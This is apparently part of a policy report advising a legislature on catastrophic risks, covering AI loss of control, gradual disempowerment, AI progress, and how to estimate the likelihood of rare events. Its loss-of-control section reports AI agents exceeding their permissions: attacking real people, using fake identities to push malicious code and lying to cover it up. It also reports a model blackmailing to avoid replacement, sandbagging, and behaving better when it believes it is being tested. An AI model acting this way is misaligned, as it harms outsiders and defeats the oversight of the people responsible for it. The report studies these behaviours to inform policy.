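AISI's Zero Energy test indicates what may come next. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, which AISI hardened with outside experts and without planting vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

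No human defenders were watching the simulated network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI considers the result a minimum because better tools or a human partner could improve on it.

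Even so, this evidence does not show how attackers could keep power or water off for months despite repairs, and the lack of such a method is why cyber attack is not on the watch list. The committee should review that decision sooner than it otherwise would, because it assumes that engineers can outpace attackers, and attackers are getting faster.

### Loss of control

On the evidence available in late 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require.

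The argument for worrying about advanced AI starts with how developers make it. They train a model by rewarding behaviour that gets tasks done, rather than by writing out its goals, and then test it to find out what they have made. A model trained this way may pursue a task by means its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that almost any goal also gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. To cause a catastrophe, such a system would have to hide what it was doing, get hold of computers its developers didn't control, and keep running while people tried to stop it.

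At the end of 2025, the evidence for these steps came from controlled experiments. In the trends report, AISI found that the best models passed about 60% of a set of simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other machines, though it doubted they would succeed under real conditions. Models could also deliberately underperform when testers told them to. In announcing the report, the government stressed that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

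That changed seven months later, on 28 July 2026, when AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The test required agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had run it 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, a restricted model made by the American company Anthropic, and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or about one in five.

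In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities, one of which it used to vouch for the code. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent replaced it with a new variant and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A maintainer refused the malicious code. In a separate run, an agent publicly posted account details and instructions for other agents attempting the same task, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

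AISI had made misconduct easier than in ordinary use by turning off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, allowing internet access and giving no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the task led the agent to conclude that there was no legitimate solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

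In its written reasoning, the agent often concluded that real people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attacks by recreating the situation in simulation. When they edited the agent's summary of its progress to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, as The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also wrongly classified real people as simulated, but never simulated people as real.

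The problem was worst in Mythos 5, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13% (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A committee should want that disagreement settled, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test offers little reassurance.

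AISI's incident was one of several. OpenAI admitted in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and compromised accounts on four other services (TechSpot). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which testers told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched its records, including reviewing 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

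Direct evidence now shows that agents will sometimes attack and deceive outsiders without being asked to. The evidence for full loss of control is much weaker. AISI's staff shut everything down within about an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

### Gradual transfer of decisions

A society could also lose control without any agent breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems did most of that work, leaders would have less reason to care what people wanted. A company or country that kept people in charge might lose out to faster rivals. Each transfer of responsibility could look sensible at the time, but people might later be unable to reverse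 the process.

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs, because they adopt their own products first. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), AISI's directors, included figures from the companies in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to Inc. Russia's summary, Anthropic's models did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

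According to AISI's *Technical primer*, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But if agents write more code than people can read, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept their output without enough scrutiny.

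The transfer of work is well documented, at least in one industry. The claim that it could become irreversible still rests on argument, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle it in advance. Organisations do sometimes bring work back from suppliers they have come to depend on, at a cost. Like a permanent world dictatorship, an irreversible transfer could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the US Act.

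### How fast things are moving

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has probably the best-known measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length, called the time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

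A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. But a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and most jobs include work that is harder to score, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours. Bengio and colleagues applied a stricter standard and found that at the end of 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

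AISI's figures also show progress speeding up. It earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to less than five months. It says the strongest models since then are improving even faster.

AI's role in developing AI may explain part of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR assessment from November, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. If AI systems eventually did all the work of developing their successors, that would be recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) stated that the company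 had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

This possibility prompted the letter from AISI's directors, which the government published on 30 November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell told the Prime Minister that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Their main conclusion was that AI could outpace human efforts to supervise and control it if it keeps developing as it is now, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* adds that the directors knew of no method that could fully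 ensure models act as their developers intend.

The directors were frank about the letter's limits. According to Inc. Russia, they thought AI could substantially speed up technological progress as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow this down, as could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data came from the developers' own internal estimates. Like any public body, AISI also has some interest in its subject being seen as important. The letter is best read as the judgement of well-informed officials who have seen material that legislators haven't, and a committee should ask them to explain it in person.

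### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most developed alternative view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Both know the evidence from working on the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining under human control.

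Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between what AI can do in a laboratory and what people use it for. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too. Adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and customers want evidence before they trust a new system.

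This bears directly on loss of control. An AI system has power only if someone connects it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons, and a sensible organisation would first see whether it performs well on less important work. A system prone to misreading its instructions disastrously should therefore fail early, when the damage is small. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers never intended, as the most speculative of the risks they consider.

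They are also doubtful about trying to make models that nobody can misuse. A request to write a persuasive email may come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. They would put more effort into defences elsewhere, such as email filters and faster software fixes, and they point out that defenders can use AI too.

Another group of critics doubts the tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI itself, compare research on scheming by AI models with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers had reported chimpanzees combining signs into sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think the AI research has similar faults, in that it relies on striking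 anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and describes models in terms that assume humanlike motives.

The July incident is open to some of the same criticism. It came from a small number of runs under conditions that encouraged bad behaviour, and one model accounted for most of it. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

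### How well the sceptical case holds up

Slow adoption offers less protection if the danger can arise inside the AI companies. They use their most powerful models for months before releasing them, and they delegate research to those models as fast as they can. The Hugging Face attack did not depend on customer adoption.

The expectation that dangerous systems will fail early assumes that behaviour in small matters predicts behaviour in large ones, which may not hold for models that can recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The scenario was highly artificial, and a model's statements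 may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But if models do behave better when they believe they are being tested, ordinary tests could make them look safer than they are.

An OpenAI researcher goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers will learn almost nothing from future experiments about how the models would behave without human constraints. This goes too far, given how much AISI learned by varying the details of the July incident, but it does show that weak tests are no reason for complacency. The researcher concedes that critics have a point about benchmarks, which may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate novel real-world situations.

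Summerfield and colleagues' demand for controls was fair, and AISI's follow-up partly met it. Järviniemi and colleagues changed one fact at a time, compared several models and measured how often each one attacked. They can't tell what, if anything, a model intends, but that hardly matters to a software maintainer being attacked.

In July, ordinary precautions worked. One person refused to approve suspicious code, another opened it inside a secure environment, and security staff noticed odd traffic. AISI wrote that in several cases the precautions worked only narrowly and depended on human vigilance. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument remains persuasive: anyone who expects a catastrophe needs to explain how an agent would defeat such precautions repeatedly, on a large scale, after people had noticed. Nobody has yet shown this outside theory.

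The two sides disagree less about monitoring than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect better evidence about AI and make society more resilient, and a watch list can support both. They would object more to drastic restrictions based on speculation.

### Is it still unlikely and decades away?

In October 2023 the British government said it could not rule out an existential threat from AI, though its science advisers thought one "highly unlikely" (City AM's *No10*). Two years later Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, listed AI systems that evade human control among potential future risks, but stressed that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" (House of Lords Library). The letter of November 2026 was much more urgent.

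Legislatures can no longer safely assume that an AI catastrophe is decades away. The early steps towards loss of control have happened, and AISI's directors think progress could speed up substantially next year. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, but a catastrophe might happen before then.

An AI catastrophe may still be unlikely. No experiment has measured its probability, and expert estimates vary widely. But even an unlikely catastrophe could happen soon, as has been true of nuclear war for most people's lifetimes.

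For a legislature, a shorter time scale matters even if the probability stays low. The Lords committee on extreme risks took fourteen months to report after it was created. A time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about fifteenfold in that time, so a committee working at that pace could publish findings about systems no longer in use. A report every ten years, as the US Act requires, would be of little use for AI. A committee needs at least a yearly hearing on loss of control and the power to call an extra one after a serious incident.

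It also needs information that it currently has no reliable way to get. AISI tests models through voluntary agreements with the companies, and governments may learn late about systems that the companies use only internally. After the Hugging Face attack, a parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (UK Parliament). These questions are sensible however likely a catastrophe is, because the answers would also help legislators deal with ordinary cyber attacks.

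"Artificial intelligence" is too broad for a single entry on the watch list. Help with biological attack belongs under engineered pathogens, where the committee will already hear from people who know how laboratories work. Cyber attack can stay with the agencies responsible for it, subject to the earlier review. Loss of control should have its own entry because the harm could be immense and irreversible, the relevant capabilities are growing quickly, and AISI can warn about a model but depends on the developer's cooperation to examine it. The gradual transfer of decisions to AI also needs its own entry because it is a chronic risk, and there may never be a single incident that prompts a legislature to discuss it. A committee could start by asking each ministry which of its decisions now depend on AI and how long it would take to resume making them without it.

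## Estimating the likelihood of something that has never happened

Once a committee has a watch list, ministers and voters will ask how likely each event on it is. Most of these events have never happened, so nobody can count past cases, but people have still estimated their probabilities. Some methods need a long record of similar events, while others need only a group of people willing to guess carefully. Planners who distrust the guesses can write scenarios without probabilities.

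### Converting between periods

Estimates are hard to compare when one gives a chance per year and another a chance by 2100. If the chance of an event in any one year is *p*, the chance that it doesn't happen that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it doesn't happen in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. At 1% a year it gives 100%, but the correct figure is about 63%.

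| Chance per year | Over a five-year parliament | Over 30 years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 60% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids but probably wrong for a new technology. If a 9.5% risk over a century fell entirely within the ten years when people were learning to control the technology, the chance in each of those years would be about 1%, ten times the average rate. A committee that hears an estimate of the risk by 2100 should ask when the forecaster thinks most of the danger will come.

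### Counting past events

Counting works best for natural hazards. In RAND's assessment, Willis and colleagues give a rate of one supereruption in about 15,000 years, which comes to roughly 0.7% over a century. They estimate that an asteroid about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly every 100 years, and one about 3 kilometres across, which would cause devastation worldwide, every 10 million years. Astronomers can also track many asteroids individually, so they don't have to rely on averages.

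Nuclear war has a much shorter record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, since August 1945. If the true chance of such use had been 0.1% a year, 81 years without it would have been 92% likely. At 1% a year it would have been 44% likely, and at 3% about 8%. This record is therefore decent evidence against a risk much above 3% a year, but it barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 1%, a difference that matters a great deal over a century.

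Past events are also a poor guide when the next one differs in kind. The British government's planning figure for a new coronavirus, for example, proved far too low. The historical record is no use for estimating the likelihood of human extinction, because people can only observe a history in which humans survived.

### Modelling the causal chain

Some of the steps towards an event may have happened even if the event itself never has. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a capable group attempts an attack with an engineered pathogen, a 5% chance that a group which tries makes a dangerous pathogen, a 20% chance that it then releases the pathogen effectively, and a 10% chance that the outbreak escapes control. The product is 0.01% a year, or 1 in 10,000.

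The answer is less precise than it looks, because errors in the four guesses multiply. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the product could be out by a factor of 81 in either direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, and an error of about ninefold would be more typical. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel. For example, someone who overrates terrorists' competence will probably overrate it at every step. The calculation also leaves out any route to catastrophe the analyst hasn't thought of, which makes the total too low.

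The mathematician Martin Hellman applied this kind of analysis to nuclear war and estimated the risk at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Willis and colleagues report that a 1% annual risk compounds to about 54% by 2100. The ends of Hellman's range compound to about 21% and 90% over the same period. A committee could reasonably conclude that the risk is serious, but it couldn't use this estimate to tell whether a new treaty had reduced the risk by a tenth.

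Models are more useful for deciding where to intervene. In the pathogen example, halving the probability of any one step halves the overall probability, so a committee can ask which step a law could affect most cheaply. It can also request research on the guess with the least evidence behind it.

A forecast can be badly wrong about the date even when its model of the mechanism is right. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Cotra projected the growth in computing power, allowed for more efficient methods, and compared the result with five guesses at how much computing power an AGI would need, one of them based on the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions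 have held up well, but the headline date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

These calculations are very sensitive to growth rates. If AGI needed a million times more effective computing power than developers had, they would reach it in about twenty years with the supply doubling every year, or in about ten with it quadrupling.

### Asking experts

Surveys of experts can estimate a risk without a model or historical data. They are quick, and they can show a committee whether specialists broadly agree. But the people who understand a technology best may know little about the conditions outside their field that affect whether it causes harm.

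Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, predicted in 2016 that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years, but it still is. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for the mistake. Hospitals did more scans as scans became cheaper, and he had based his view of the whole profession on one former student, who disliked company and only read scans.

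Experts have also underestimated how fast a technology would advance. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts the first Millennium problem as solved by AI in September 2026. Because experts err in both directions, a committee can't correct their estimates by always adjusting them the same way.

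The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of expert. Members of the public gave estimates of the chance of human extinction about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), an employee of the institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, said the size of this effect had surprised the team. People who work with probabilities should be less affected by the wording, but nobody in that discussion knew how much less.

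80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, but it did not find any group especially reliable.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by rewarding accuracy and making people explain their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used them to identify "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Such forecasters get frequent feedback, which isn't available to someone predicting extinction by 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged that ordinary tournaments were poorly suited to such questions because feedback was slow and good short-term substitutes were hard to find.

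The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to design a better forecasting exercise. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say, because they could not reward accuracy on forecasts for 2100.

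The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If the risk were constant, the catastrophe figures would be about 0.29% and 0.12% a year. The groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of argument. The paper points out that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing new evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when there is little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how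 worried other people were.

Some participants had simpler explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the original argument in the meantime. Others blamed the written format or thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If they are right, a better-run discussion might have closed more of the gap.

The experts may also not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and existential risk is a common concern in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each subject.

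The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from nuclear war was 0.074%, about seven times their estimate for engineered pathogens. Toby Ord had put existential risk from engineered pathogens about thirty times higher than that from nuclear war. Existential risk, as Ord defines it, includes more than extinction, but that can't easily explain a reversal of this size. At probabilities this small, even skilled people may have little more than a sense that one danger is remote and another is very remote.

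### What the short-term questions showed

The tournament also included questions that would have answers within a few years. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so than the experts. Across four measures, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

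For climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed 10,000. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

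Neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or figures that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will score well on rare disasters every year until one occurs, so its success is not evidence that extreme risks are low.

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whom to trust about 2100, although the organisers had hoped it would. The superforecasters' poor results on AI weaken one argument for a low estimate, that powerful AI is a long way off, but someone can be wrong about how fast AI will advance and still be right about whether it will kill people.

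The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. If a committee can ask twenty people for separate forecasts, it should do so before it hears from the most eloquent of them.

### More recent forecasts of AI

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives results from April and May.

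The panel used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

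The experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and 2050 is the median date if it does arrive this century. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which works out at about 20% overall. For a legislature planning for the 2030s, the 20% is more useful than the median. All of these figures estimate when AGI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

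The question is also about what a majority of panellists will agree on, which may differ from what will be true. The two have been confused before. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error involving a question on which panellists had to predict other panellists' conclusions.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts became outdated almost at once. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

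Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, published in October 2026, found the same pattern more widely. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd reckoned that someone would have done quite well by assuming that whatever company leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months.

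Todd's own forecasts were higher than most and still too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two errors. The first was to assume that the faster progress since 2024 might slow towards the older trend. The second was to expect scores to rise by a steady number of points, when a rise from 10% to 20% can be about as easy as one from 2% to 4%.

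Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concern test results and company revenue. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or economic output so far. They have also done well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median one-year forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, against an actual score of 40.7%. But the same people underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill, expecting 62% when the best model scored 82%.

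On this record, a committee can put some trust in a one-year forecast of what AI will be able to do, and should assume that longer forecasts are more likely to underestimate the pace of progress than to overestimate it. Forecasts of how AI will affect society have a different record, as Hinton's mistake illustrates. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe requires both kinds of forecast.

### RAND's case against relying on probabilities

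Congress had asked for estimates of the likelihood of six hazards, ranging from asteroids to AI, over the next 30 years, wherever such estimates were feasible and credible. Willis and colleagues reported some numbers but decided not to base their assessment on them, even though the request gave them good reason to rank the hazards by probability.

Their first reason was lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists don't fully understand how abrupt climate change would unfold. The team thought formal methods of collecting expert judgement would fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, so confidence in any figure would be low for the foreseeable future.

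The second reason was that the probabilities rest on different kinds of evidence. A probability for asteroids comes from craters and telescope observations, while one for AI comes mostly from argument. Listing them in one column makes them look like the same kind of fact, and Willis and colleagues thought this would hide more information than it revealed.

They instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could lead to disaster, what would follow, how good the evidence was, and what anyone could do about it. This separates the well-understood parts of a causal chain from the rest. For nuclear war, for instance, it separates the immediate effects of the weapons, which scientists can model, from whether a leader will order an attack.

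The assessment considers four kinds of consequence:

- Mortality, in bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- Ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems on which people depend.
- Societal instability, meaning the disruption of economies and governments.
- Reduced human capability, meaning the loss of such things as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

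For the last three, the team also considered how intense the damage would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. A death toll alone would miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but left no working government. The team admits that the fourth category is hard to measure, but without it there would be little to record about a gradual transfer of decisions to AI.

A chart plots the quality of the evidence against the geographic extent of the harm. For small asteroids, the local effects of a large eruption, and storms made worse by climate change, the evidence is fairly good and the damage would be regional. Governments can start planning for these with the emergency systems they already have. A global nuclear war, a deliberately engineered pandemic and an AI system with aims of its own need new kinds of response, new institutions and more research. The team placed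 the hazards by judgement, so their exact positions on the chart mean little.

The chart is a better guide to the type of action than a list of probabilities would be. But the accompanying advice to develop plans once the evidence is adequate is risky. For AI, the team found little evidence of any kind in 2024, and by July 2026 AI agents were attacking real people's accounts and software. A government that had waited for better evidence before planning would have had to improvise. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by also recommending plans that can adapt to uncertainty nobody can resolve.

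The objection to a league table of probabilities is convincing, but it doesn't mean a committee can do without numbers. A committee that gives loss of control one hearing a year and solar geoengineering one every few years has already made a judgement about their relative likelihood and harm. If members write that judgement down as numbers, even as a wide range, others can challenge it. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 5 to one member and 1 in 10,000 to another, and they might never find out that they disagree.

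### Scenarios without probabilities

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, goes further than RAND by leaving estimates of likelihood outside its scope. It describes five ways AI might develop by the end of the decade. It argues that planners can't resolve deep uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities, but can test whether a policy would cope with several different futures.

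The method dates from an earlier version, prepared in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Officials first identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The officials removed those that were implausible or contradictory, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth factor, alongside AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people use it, and cooperation between countries.

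The scenarios assume no intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. The table does this for one existing policy, the voluntary agreements under which the AI Security Institute tests companies' models. The judgements in the last column only illustrate the method and are not the government's.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Would voluntary testing still work? |
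|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, few organisations adopt AI widely, and security measures contain most harms | Probably |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but capable AI is widely available and security measures struggle | Only in part, since many developers would have no agreement |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most intellectual tasks, people supervise it, and international standards hold | Probably |
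| Transformation Economy | AI is similarly capable, but people no longer supervise most tasks and profits go mainly overseas | Doubtful, since Britain would have less influence over the companies |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and companies neglect safety as they race | Probably not |

On these judgements, voluntary testing is a weak choice in three of the five futures. A committee could conclude this without deciding which future is most likely, then ask whether a legal duty to cooperate would do better in those three without doing much harm in the other two.

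Scenarios also have weaknesses. A committee can't work out how much to spend from scenarios alone, because a measure that helps only in Take-Off might be essential or a waste of money, depending on how likely Take-Off is. Officials can also plan for the most comfortable scenario and treat the rest as background reading. And scenarios still depend on judgments of probability, since someone had to decide which combinations were too implausible to keep, so a committee should ask to see the ones that were rejected.

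### Using a contested number

Legislators will usually see these estimates one at a time, in a witness's evidence or a newspaper, so they should first ask for the range. A single figure may be the median of a group whose members disagree enormously, and another group's median may be several times higher or lower. Legislators should also check what period the estimate covers, how it defines catastrophe, whether it assumes a condition (such as "if AGI arrives this century"), and whether respondents answered in percentages or odds.

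Legislators can then ask witnesses to explain their reasoning step by step. Two witnesses may both say 5% for different reasons. One may think that dangerous AI is nearly certain but easy to control, and the other that it is improbable but would be unstoppable, so they would recommend different laws. It also helps to ask each witness what evidence would make them double or halve their estimate, because the answer may suggest something to monitor.

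A forecaster's record deserves attention only on the kind of question it covers. Good results on one-year AI benchmark questions are a reason to trust someone about next year's benchmarks, but the tournament's results so far suggest they are very weak evidence about extinction. The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. Researchers can then begin to test whether forecasters who are right about five to eight years ahead hold different views of the long run. Even a distinguished witness has no track record in forecasting unless they have recorded forecasts that could turn out wrong.

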